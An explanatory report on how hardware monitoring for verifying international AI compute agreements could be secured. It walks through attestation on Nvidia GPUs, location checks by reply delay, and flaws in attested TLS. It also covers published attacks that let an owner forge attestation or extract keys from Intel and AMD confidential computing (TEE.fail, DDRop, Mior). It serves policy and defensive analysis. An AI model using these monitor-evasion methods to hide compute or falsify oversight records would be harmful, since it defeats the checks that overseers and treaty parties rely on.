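# Securing the monitoring systems that would verify AI agreements

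## What would be monitored, and who might tamper with it

Verification means checking whether the parties to an international agreement keep to it. An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) might cap the size of the systems that states and companies train, or require them to announce large projects in advance. A member that secretly broke such a rule could gain a commercial or military lead over those that kept it, so each member would want evidence of whether the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that governments play a major role in AI development and that the parties most likely to cheat are states with ample money and skill.

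Most proposals rely on evidence from computing hardware. Training an advanced AI system takes thousands of specialised processors, called accelerators or AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for monitoring them: training needs physical infrastructure that draws a lot of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and the number of arithmetic operations in a training run is a rough measure of the resulting system's capabilities.

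The chips, and most of the sensors and software that would report on them, sit on the premises of the party under inspection. The companies that designed this equipment can still update it, and each is subject to one government or another. If members cannot agree on how to check a limit, they may drop the limit. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts how, in the 1963 test-ban talks, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year, Washington asked for seven, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

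### The claims and the chain of evidence

Daley considers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China under which each side declares any training run above a set size before it begins. A jointly governed secretariat receives records of chip use, compares them with inventories and asks for access when something looks wrong.

In a hypothetical case, state A, the host state, has declared 10,000 accelerators in one data centre. The vendor, a company in state B, designed the chips and supplies their software updates. A joint body receives reports on behalf of all members. Members must declare any training run above 10^26 arithmetic operations.

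The simplest claim to check is that the chips are still where A said they were. Inspectors could count them and install cameras. Servers at known locations could also send each chip challenges over the network and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than about 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The timing limits how far away the answering device can be, but that device is certain to be the declared chip only if no other device holds the chip's secret key. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem.

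The joint body would also want to know how much computing the chips have done. Suppose each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second. The whole site would then perform 10^19 a second and reach the limit in 10^7 seconds, or 116 days. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting that builds on this arithmetic. The site keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors confirm as much of it as they can, and the site then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. If A could account for nine tenths of its chip-hours, a secret run on the remaining tenth would take more than three years to reach the limit.

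The accounting needs a trustworthy meter. The H100, an accelerator from the US company Nvidia, already contains counters for operations, memory access and power use. Ansari considers these counters the weakest basis for a meter that must resist tampering by a hostile owner, because Nvidia built them for debugging and because firmware can access them.

Establishing what kind of work the chips did is harder. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Classifiers that also use network and processor activity have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, but Ansari found no systematic test against an operator who disguises the work. An operator might also split a large training run into smaller ones. Analysts at RAND, a US research institute, calculated that a run the size of the one that trained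 the language model BLOOM, 5.8 × 10^23 operations, could pass as 58 separate runs of 10^22. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, though they concede that building one would be difficult.

All this evidence would travel along a monitoring chain, from a chip or sensor, through reporting software, to a record and a judgement. In the example, the chain starts in the factory, where the vendor puts a private key into each chip. A private key is a secret number paired with a public key, which anyone may know because nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it. A chip can use its private key to attach a digital signature to a message. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the matching private key made the signature and that nobody has changed the message since.

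In A's data centre, firmware reads the chips' meters, and the chips sign the readings. Firmware is the built-in software that starts a device and controls its hardware, and the vendor can usually replace it with an update. Reporting software collects the readings, adds those from the site's power sensors and computes a hash of each day's log. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one. The joint body stores the hash so that A cannot substitute another log later. A chip might also send an attestation, which is a signed statement of its identity and the software it has loaded. Analysts at the joint body compare this information with A's declarations and decide whether anything needs explaining.

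The signature on a reading shows which key signed it, but not that the meter counted correctly. Someone who can alter the meter or its firmware can therefore produce false readings with valid signatures.

### Four harms and the parties that could cause them

Most of the literature focuses on hidden violations. For example, State A might train a system above the limit while the joint body's record shows idle chips or ordinary commercial work.

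Someone could also use the same weaknesses to frame A, by altering a log or signing invented readings with a stolen key. A would struggle to prove its innocence, since the best evidence of what its chips were doing may be the work it most wants to keep secret.

Someone can spy through the monitor without falsifying anything. Records of when A's chips ran, for how long and at what load reveal a good deal about A's AI programme. Daley argues that this problem is self-reinforcing because providing more assurance exposes more valuable information, limiting exposure leaves more doubt, and better analysis extracts more from the same records, about both compliance and other matters.

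The remaining harm is misuse of a remote off-switch. Some designs let a chip run at full speed only while an authority keeps renewing its licence. In one scheme that RAND analysts describe, a chip falls to 1 per cent of its performance when the licence lapses, which would leave A's 10,000 accelerators doing the work of 100. Whoever controlled renewal could threaten to withhold it in a trade dispute or on the eve of a war. An agreement can omit the switch, but it would lose that means of enforcement. Even without the switch, a vendor that can replace firmware can disable chips with a bad update.

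| Party | Access | Harms within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Host state (A) | Possession of chips, sensors, buildings and cables for years; authority over site staff | Hidden violations |
| Vendor | Chip designs, factory-installed keys, firmware and updates | All four, on every chip of a given model |
| Vendor's government (B) | Legal power over the vendor; intelligence services | False accusations, spying, misuse of an off-switch; hidden violations at its own sites |
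| Insider at the joint body | Incoming reports, stored records, perhaps a share in control of an off-switch | False accusations, leaks of secrets, suppression of evidence against a favoured state |
| Outsider, such as a third state or a criminal group | Network connections, software flaws, stolen passwords | Theft of reports, forged or deleted evidence, sabotage through an off-switch |

The host has physical access to the chips and plenty of time, but it has to tamper with them more or less one by one. The vendor may never see the data centre, but it can affect all 10,000 chips with a single change to a design or an update. State B's position is awkward for everyone else because it has legal power over the company whose chips produce the evidence, and it may also be A's rival and a fellow member of the agreement. When B's own data centres are inspected, B is both the host state and the vendor's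 government.

These suspicions have already surfaced in a dispute over Nvidia's chips. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025), a senior US official said in August 2025 that Washington was exploring better location tracking to curb smuggling, and Beijing had summoned Nvidia the week before to discuss such tracking and other alleged security risks. Nvidia later built location verification technology. Nellis and Martina's *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reports that China's top cybersecurity regulator questioned the company about backdoors (hidden ways past a chip's security features) that the United States might use. Nvidia strongly denies that any exist.

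A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify that advanced chips stay in authorised places. Its supporters say in a fact sheet, *The Chip Security Act*, that the bill forbids kill switches, but the wording they quote only rules out reading the bill as requiring one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, an American policy group, objects on behalf of everyone who would own such chips. Its *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites as a precedent the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. A researcher at AT&T exposed a major design flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever contained it. A monitoring feature is likewise an extra way into the chip, and outsiders will look for mistakes in it.

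### Where things stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement uses chips, sensors or reporting software to check AI development. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, China and the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI-related incidents. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), matches Wu's in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wu adds that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for keeping humans in command.

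Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that will work. Through an incident channel, each government sends what it chooses to, rather than measurements that the other side can check.

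Company commitments are also voluntary. Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed a one-page accord at the White House in September that promised internal controls and outside auditors. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that the accord names no consequences for a company that ignores it. The six have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

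Laws with thresholds for computing power have not solved this problem either. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' self-reported figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. In November, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study of what the two countries might check and how. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable, mutually acceptable arrangements need further research and testing.

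Engineers have built prototypes of some parts of these monitoring systems. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated the use of signal delay to check the location of H100 chips. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how third parties could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. The techniques in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) range from cryptographic proofs to analogue sensors. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, still calls verification an orphaned problem that many influential people have noticed but too few have organised to solve.

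Ansari's April 2026 survey gives the fullest picture of how ready the mechanisms are. It rates 20 of them on a four-step scale: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Some appear at more than one level because they have both an easy and a hard version.

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud usage and billing records; workload classification at cooperative sites; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data | Physical inspection | Refusal of cloud access; export controls; licensing based on reports |
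| Near term | Classification that resists evasion; identity checks on cloud customers; location checks in software; chip registry | Remote attestation with commercial technology | Limits on networking outside the chip; controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Needs research and development | Operation meters on the chip | Attestation of whole AI workloads; cryptographic proof of training; a separate guard processor beside the chip; remote attestation that withstands states | Off-switches; remote disablement; licences enforced in hardware |
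| Speculative | | Training runs that start only with several parties' keys | Networking limits inside the chip; political acceptance of remote disablement |

From this Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. The survey lists six mechanisms as the core of treaty verification, and four of them (on-chip meters, proof of training, guard processors and off-switches) still need research and development. The other two are more mature, since inspectors can already visit data centres and controls on chipmaking equipment are partly in force. Scher and Thiergart expect physical access to replace much of the missing technology, if governments will grant it. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and Ansari acknowledges that chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further along in private.

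The timetable is tight. Ansari adopts an earlier estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and 4 more years to spread widely enough. If work began in April 2026, they would be widespread enough between late 2031 and 2034. Requiring such features in new chips is practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced ones, and the survey estimates that this period will end between 2032 and 2036.

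### Evidence of tampering as the standard

Equipment is tamper-proof if attempts to interfere with it fail, and tamper-evident if they leave a trace. Ansari argues that AI agreements should aim for tamper-evident equipment, basing the argument on three tiers of adversary. Commercial firms that want to avoid fees or reporting will mostly look for flaws in software and licence checks, which known protections can largely address. Well-funded groups outside government can also physically attack selected chips. Against both, the equipment is good enough once cheating costs more than complying.

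States are the top tier of attackers, with laboratories that can take a chip apart and alter its circuits. No one can promise that a chip will withstand such a laboratory indefinitely. But each chip has to be attacked separately, and Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of them. The realistic aim is to ensure that a state that attacks its own chips leaves evidence for inspectors to find. The model for this approach is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material.

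The example supports this argument. To finish a secret run of 10^26 operations within a year, A would have to divert about 3,200 of its 10,000 chips. If each diverted chip carried a visible trace, a random sample of ten chips would have about a 98 per cent chance (1 − 0.68^10) of including at least one of them. A could tamper with a few dozen chips and probably escape notice, but those chips would need decades to reach the limit.

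The calculation assumes that inspectors are allowed to choose which chips to inspect and know what a trace looks like. With all 10,000 chips, A needs only 116 days to finish the forbidden system, so an annual inspection might not prove the violation until months afterward.

Tamper evidence helps much less against the vendor. Ansari regards a compromised supply chain, in which someone inserts a backdoor during design or manufacture, as the more serious threat from states. All 10,000 chips would then carry the same flaw with their seals intact, so comparing them with each other would not reveal it. To find it, the joint body would need a trustworthy reference for the design and a way to learn what software each chip is running.

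## How a chip proves what it is running

The joint body would normally rely on attestation to learn what software a distant chip is running. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes the roles that internet standards assign to the parties. An attester produces evidence about its own state, and a verifier judges that evidence. An endorser vouches for the hardware, and a reference-value provider supplies the values that approved software should produce. In the running example, the chip is the attester, the joint body is the verifier, and the vendor would fill the other two roles.

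### From the factory to the signed report

Suppose A's accelerators are Nvidia H100s, which are graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common kind of AI accelerator. Nvidia publishes little about how these GPUs attest themselves. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed the process in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) by intercepting messages between the chip and its driver software and comparing them with patents and other public documents.

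During manufacture, the factory burns a unique secret key into fuses on the chip. Nobody can change the key afterwards, and only one security processor on the chip can read it. This key is the chip's root of trust, because every later check depends on it. The joint body has to trust that Nvidia and its manufacturers kept no copy and that A cannot extract the key.

Nvidia also signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. A chain of five certificates connects the key that signs the chip's reports to Nvidia's self-signed root certificate. The verifier uses its own stored copy of the root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. The joint body is trusting Nvidia to certify only chips that it made.

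Each time the chip starts, it goes through secure boot. Permanent code checks Nvidia's signature on the first piece of firmware before running it, and each piece then checks the next. A cannot install its own firmware unless it finds a flaw. Nvidia can install anything it signs, and so could a government that controlled Nvidia's signing key.

While the firmware loads, the chip computes hashes, called measurements, of the firmware and of the chip's settings. It derives a second key from its fused secret and some of these measurements, and uses that key to sign the reports. The joint body must trust the chip's permanent code and circuits to measure correctly, though outsiders can barely inspect either. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two processors on the chip produces the report, because an Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents contradict each other.

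The joint body now sends a challenge, a random number it has never used before, and the chip must include that number in its answer. Otherwise A could record a good report in January and send it again in June. The joint body relies only on its own source of random numbers for this step.

The chip returns a signed report with 64 measurement records, and the joint body checks the signature against the certificates. Each type of hardware has its own report format, so verifiers usually run checking code from the hardware's maker. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues point out that a bug or backdoor in that code can compromise the whole verifier. *TrustMee* confines the code to a sandbox, which limits the damage, but the joint body would still depend on the code to interpret the report correctly.

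To interpret the measurements, the verifier reads the firmware and driver versions from the report, downloads Nvidia's signed list of expected hashes for those versions, and compares the measurements with the list. A match shows that the chip loaded the software Nvidia published, but not that the published firmware counts operations accurately. The joint body must rely on Nvidia's assurance for that unless someone else can examine the code. A public log of approved software would at least let every member see the same list.

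The verifier also checks with an Nvidia online service whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked, for example because a key leaked. This check works only if Nvidia learns of leaks and acts on them. B could also use it to make false accusations, by ordering Nvidia to revoke the certificates of A's chips so that accurate reports from those chips fail verification.

Every step except the challenge depends on the vendor, so attestation protects the joint body much better from A than from Nvidia or its government.

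### The processor beside the accelerator

An H100 can provide this protection only with a server whose main processor (CPU) has a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area meant to keep its contents safe even from the machine's owner. The industry calls the use of TEEs confidential computing. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists the two technologies that qualify, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV.

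Both protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one. The CPU encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the software that A uses to manage the server should be unable to read or change it. The owner cannot access the GPU's memory either, and data is encrypted when it crosses the exposed link between the two processors. The program that checks the GPU's report normally runs inside the protected virtual machine, so a joint body in another country would first have to check the virtual machine itself.

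*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that combines the two checks. An Intel CPU measures the virtual machine when the server creates it. Software inside the virtual machine obtains the GPU's report, and the CPU signs a statement that covers both the measurement and the report. A monitoring system could use the same arrangement for its reporting software. If A altered that software before loading it, the measurement would change.

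This arrangement requires trusting a second vendor. Gu and colleagues warn that anyone who breaks into the protected virtual machine effectively defeats the GPU's protection as well, and they cite a series of flaws in both Intel's and AMD's technology. They also found weaknesses in the link to the GPU. Commands were encrypted, but most of the accompanying control data was not, which exposed some of the chip's activity and might have allowed an attacker to disrupt the order of commands. They reported these findings to Nvidia.

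### What current Nvidia systems cover

Some older papers state that confidential computing cannot span several GPUs, which was true of many systems at the time. Gu and colleagues could assign only one H100 to a protected virtual machine on their server, and NVIDIA (2025) still listed its newer B200 for single-GPU use in release notes from August 2025. A later driver added multi-GPU support, and a user confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems were working in a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*

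| Nvidia generation | Largest protected unit | Links between its GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | One server with eight GPUs | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | One server with eight GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | One rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted |

According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin rack is the first to extend the protection across CPUs, GPUs and all the links between them. NVIDIA says the platform's chips are in full production.

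Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much the protection slows a server with eight B200s by running the same work with and without it. Running a finished language model was about 1 to 3 per cent slower when they configured the software well, and 30 to 40 per cent slower with unsuitable settings. Training took 10 to 13 per cent longer in most configurations and 24 per cent longer in one that used low-precision arithmetic. Nearly all of the extra training time came from encrypted traffic between GPUs. The study measured only performance and assumed that the system was secure.

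If the 13 per cent figure held across A's whole site, a 116-day run would take 131 days. But Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, and confidential mode blocks the direct transfers between network and GPU memory that make large clusters fast, so data has to pass through the CPU. A new standard for connecting devices to protected virtual machines could restore direct transfers, but the tested equipment did not yet support it.

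The gap between servers matters because A's 10,000 accelerators would fill 1,250 eight-GPU servers. At the speed assumed in the example, one such server would need about 400 years to perform 10^26 operations, and a 72-GPU rack would need 44 years. Any run that breaks the limit must therefore spread over many protected units, and the joint body would have to combine hundreds of separate reports to reconstruct it.

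### What a valid report leaves open

Ten thousand valid reports with different keys show that at least ten thousand genuine chips exist, provided nobody has copied a key, but they do not show that A has no others. A chip in a secret data centre never receives a challenge, and a declared chip with its confidential mode switched off cannot produce such a report. Attestation can confirm entries in an inventory, but the joint body needs other evidence, such as sales records and inspections, to check whether the inventory is complete.

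An attestation report is also limited to the moment its measurements were taken. Attestation lets a customer verify the initial state of a workload and the hardware beneath it, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in protected virtual machines. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes it as typically a one-time event at start-up in commercial use. If an intruder exploits a flaw an hour later, the start-up measurements may not change. The joint body could repeat its challenge every hour, which would catch a restart with different firmware, but a fresh signature on old measurements would not show what has happened in memory since they were taken.

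Software that behaves exactly as measured can still do forbidden work, because the same training program can train a small system or one above the limit, depending on the data and settings that A gives it. Chantasantitam and colleagues address part of this problem by measuring the work itself. Their prototype hashes the data, the starting model and the result of a training step, and links them in a signed statement. Training data are often too large for protected memory, so the prototype hashes each record as the program reads it. The overhead was below 11 per cent for common operations. Such a statement could support A's account of declared work, but it would not cover work that A chose to run outside the prototype.

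Confidential mode also conflicts with putting a meter on the chip. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that full confidential mode disables the H100's performance counters because they could reveal what a customer is doing. A development mode keeps the encryption and turns the counters back on. Nvidia designed the current modes to hide a customer's activity from everyone else, but a compute limit requires the customer to disclose some of it. A treaty would therefore probably need a mode between these two, with counts that only the joint body's software can read.

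### Estimating location from delay

A valid report identifies a chip but does not show where it is. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested how well reply delays can locate rented GPUs, many of which offer no vendor attestation. They timed signals between each machine and landmarks, which are computers at known positions. Each reply time sets a maximum distance between the machine and one landmark, which gives a circle around that landmark on the map. The machine must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

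For a B200, 169 landmarks responded. One returned a physically impossible time, evidently because its owner had registered the wrong position, so Alpay and Alpay discarded it. The rest placed the machine within 44 kilometres of the data centre the provider claimed, and ruled out all 11 false locations tested. Results were worse where landmarks were scarce. An older GPU was placed within 270 kilometres of its declared site. In a test with only 30 landmarks, the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and timing alone could not distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik.

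These figures assume that signals travel at two thirds of the speed of light, as they do in ordinary optical fibre. Radio links are faster, so the joint body should assume the full speed of light for any state that could build one. This widens the tightest circle around the B200 from 79 kilometres to about 118. A circle that size shows roughly which region a chip is in, but A could move chips to a secret building across town without affecting the result.

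The host can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the answering machine is near, while a slow one proves little. The method works only if trustworthy landmarks are close to the declared site, and A would have to allow the joint body to place some on its territory.

A timely answer might also come from the wrong machine. If the reply is unsigned, a distant chip can pass the challenge to a helper near the landmark, which answers in its place. Alpay and Alpay try to prevent this by recognising each chip from tiny differences in how long its circuits take to reach memory. Their own test of whether this identifies individual chips compared two different Nvidia products. They rely on earlier research for telling apart two chips of the same model, which is the case that matters among A's 10,000.

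A reply signed with the chip's fused or derived keys would be stronger evidence, as long as those keys stay in the chip. But computing a signature takes time, and every millisecond of uncertainty about that time adds 150 kilometres to the chip's possible distance.

### A genuine machine at the wrong end of the connection

The joint body would receive A's reports over a network that A partly controls. Websites protect such connections with TLS, a protocol that encrypts traffic and uses a certificate to check who is at the other end. TLS does not reveal what software the other machine is running, so engineers have combined it with attestation. The result, attested TLS, is supposed to assure a client that it has a private connection to a particular machine running approved software.

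Recent research found that many designs do not provide this. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed protocols that send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. The client can confirm that it is dealing with a genuine protected machine but not which one, and an attacker can divert the connection to a different server. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection while the two sides are still setting it up, using a program that checks protocols mathematically. With all seven, a client could verify one machine but be connected to another.

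The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) names Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp among the affected systems. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues recommend attesting only after the connection is established, and the company Privasys switched to that method in September. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes another fix, which links the evidence to the current connection and still checks the server's identity separately.

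Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that a diverted connection is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that someone can attack physically, and proposes proving which organisation runs the machine. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues answer that the designs they studied fail even without physical access. *TEE Anchor*'s remedy would do little for a treaty, because A runs all the machines in question and can open any of them, so proof that a machine belongs to A would not make it safe.

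In the example, the joint body might verify a genuine server in A's declared data centre but then receive log files from a different machine. The chips sign individual readings, which would limit the harm, but the power data and other entries that the reporting software adds would need similar protection.

### When the attacker owns the machine

Confidential computing was developed for commercial uses, such as letting a bank rent a cloud company's server while keeping its data from the company's staff and other customers. The designers assume an attacker who controls the operating system and the network, can replace firmware, and may even remove a GPU from the server. Nvidia also aims to stop an attacker from reading data by attaching a device to the links between chips.

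Nertney and Mandakolathur say that sophisticated physical attacks are outside the scope of Nvidia's protection. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening a chip's package to probe its internal connections, which they note would be difficult and would probably ruin the chip. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude more attacks, including placing devices on the memory links and physically swapping GPUs.

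These exclusions are reasonable for a cloud company, which has contracts to honour and little to gain from dismantling its own servers. They are less reasonable for a host state, which has laboratories and years of access to the chips. A could also tolerate failures, since ruining 100 chips while learning how to open one would use up 1 per cent of its stock. Inspectors who kept count might ask where the ruined chips went. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, lists protection against physical attack by well-resourced opponents, possibly including states, among the open problems.

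The commercial model also does not guarantee that a machine will keep running, since the owner can always cut the power or disconnect the network. A bank that loses contact with its server can withhold its data and switch providers. The joint body has no such alternative when 200 of A's chips stop responding, and it cannot use attestation to determine whether they have failed, lost their network connection or begun a secret training run. An agreement would have to specify how long a chip may go without responding before inspectors can examine it in person.

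## How hardware roots of trust have failed

Since 2024, researchers have shown that several assumptions behind attestation were false in computers then in use. Most of the recent attacks target the server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, not the AI accelerator. But the main processor runs the protected virtual machine that would hold the reporting software, so an attacker who compromises the processor can falsify much of the evidence from a data centre.

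### Physical access to memory

A server's processor keeps most of its working data in separate memory modules, and anyone who opens the case can reach the connection between the processor and those modules. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the current version of SEV, therefore encrypt data before it leaves the processor. Encryption hides the data's contents, but complete protection would also require integrity, meaning the processor detects any alteration of stored data, and freshness, meaning it detects when an old copy has replaced the latest one.

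TEE.fail, an attack made public in October 2025, exploits a weakness in the encryption. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, so someone who watches the connection can recognise values that recur. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used this weakness to recover secret keys from protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. They had to open the server and control its operating system. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for watching the connection at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000, which hobbyists can afford.

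The researchers took the key on which an Intel machine's whole attestation depends, from machines that Intel rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a report about any software on any computer, even one with no protection, and the report would pass verification. On AMD's newest processors, they recovered signing keys that belonged to software inside a protected virtual machine, the kind of keys a joint body's reporting software would hold.

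They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running work outside any protected area. They presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own, so they didn't need to break the GPU's key. The software that should have tied the GPU to the right machine ran on a processor whose reports they could already forge. In A's data centre, a genuine H100's report could likewise be used to attest to a server that was doing different work.

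Neither AMD nor Intel offered a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three affected generations of server processors and maintains Intel's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Intel has also indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors, so Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

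TEE.fail only observes memory traffic, but DDRop, an attack disclosed in September 2026, changes what the processor reads. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) report building a small device that blocks some updates to memory. The processor then reads the old data and treats them as current, because they still decrypt correctly and the encryption doesn't check whether they are the latest version.

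The parts for each DDRop device cost $159 in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. An attacker who already controls the server's software needs one short visit to install the device and can do the rest in software. Earlier devices for this generation of memory had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but DDRop runs at full speed.

On Intel's TDX, the researchers replaced the measurement of a virtual machine's starting software with the measurement of a trusted one. The processor then signed a report containing the false value. The signature was genuine, and the signing key was never extracted. In TDX's default setting, they could also read another virtual machine's memory. A stricter optional setting prevents attackers from tampering with other people's virtual machines, but they can still falsify the measurement of their own. For a treaty, that exception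 matters most because A would start the virtual machine that is supposed to contain the joint body's software.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, where others had only read data. In February 2025, a team that shared members with DDRop's had warned Intel and AMD about Battering RAM, an attack on an older type of memory that needed about $50 of equipment. Both companies answered that physical access was outside their products' scope. According to SecurityWeek, Battering RAM's discoverers thought a more advanced device might also work on newer memory because the underlying weakness remained. DDRop confirmed their prediction 19 months after the first report to the vendors.

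### Control of start-up firmware

An owner can sometimes attack confidential computing without opening the server's case. AMD and Intel say that confidential computing should remain secure even if the owner controls the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. In November 2026 a team at ETH Zurich published Mior, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that needs only this control and ordinary server equipment.

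When an AMD server starts, a security processor fills in a table that records who owns each part of memory and what they may do with it. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers got start-up to finish without an error while part of the table was still blank. The hypervisor could then rewrite the protections, and it read and changed a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, a malicious virtual machine obtained signed reports that described a harmless one.

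AMD cannot rule Mior out of scope as it did TEE.fail, because its own security model treats the BIOS as untrusted. The company lists corrected security firmware dated 12 August and planned to give server makers the matching platform firmware in December. The researchers tested only one processor, from AMD's Zen 5 generation. They consider the two previous generations potentially affected but could not test them because they were unable to change the BIOS on their machines.

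Like Mior, the earlier attacks Fabricked and RMPocalypse (covered by The Hacker News in October 2025) corrupted the ownership table during start-up. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own account, describes the attack as another way of misdirecting traffic on the connections inside the processor. Mior is a separate flaw that AMD's repair for Fabricked does not address. The repeated failures suggest that the design itself is fragile, because software that AMD tells customers to distrust helps configure the machine before its protections are working.

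Skyfall, published in the same week by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, threatens secrets rather than measurements. The attack requires control of the hypervisor, and in a test it recovered a disk-encryption key from a protected virtual machine. The researchers had altered the test machine to pause at a convenient moment, though they say a real attacker could use a known technique instead. AMD has issued a fix for this flaw too. If the reporting software in A's data centre signed its logs with a key held in memory, A might steal that key and use it to sign other logs.

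A would also decide when to install the fixes. The joint body could reject reports from servers with old firmware, but this works only if servers cannot misreport their firmware version.

### An old flaw that outlived its repair

In the first versions of AMD's SEV, each chip signed its attestation reports with one fixed key. An attacker could load an old firmware version with a known flaw, extract the key and then sign reports that claimed any version. Firmware updates didn't help because the key never changed. AMD later redesigned its attestation to prevent this attack.

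SEV-SNP gives each firmware version its own key. The chip hashes a root secret repeatedly, and newer firmware receives a value from earlier in the chain. In simplified form, if versions run from 0 to 255, the chip hashes the root secret 255 − v times to produce the value for version v. Version 5 gets the result of 250 hashes, and version 20 gets the result of 235. Firmware at version 20 can hash its value 15 more times to find the value for version 5. Reversing a hash is infeasible, so an attacker who breaks version 5 cannot work out the key for version 20.

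The whole arrangement depends on the root secret. In research embargoed until May 2026, Shen and Qin (2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*) used software alone to extract this secret from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. They first exploited a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They could then recover the stored secret because AMD had protected it against reading but had not properly protected it against alteration.

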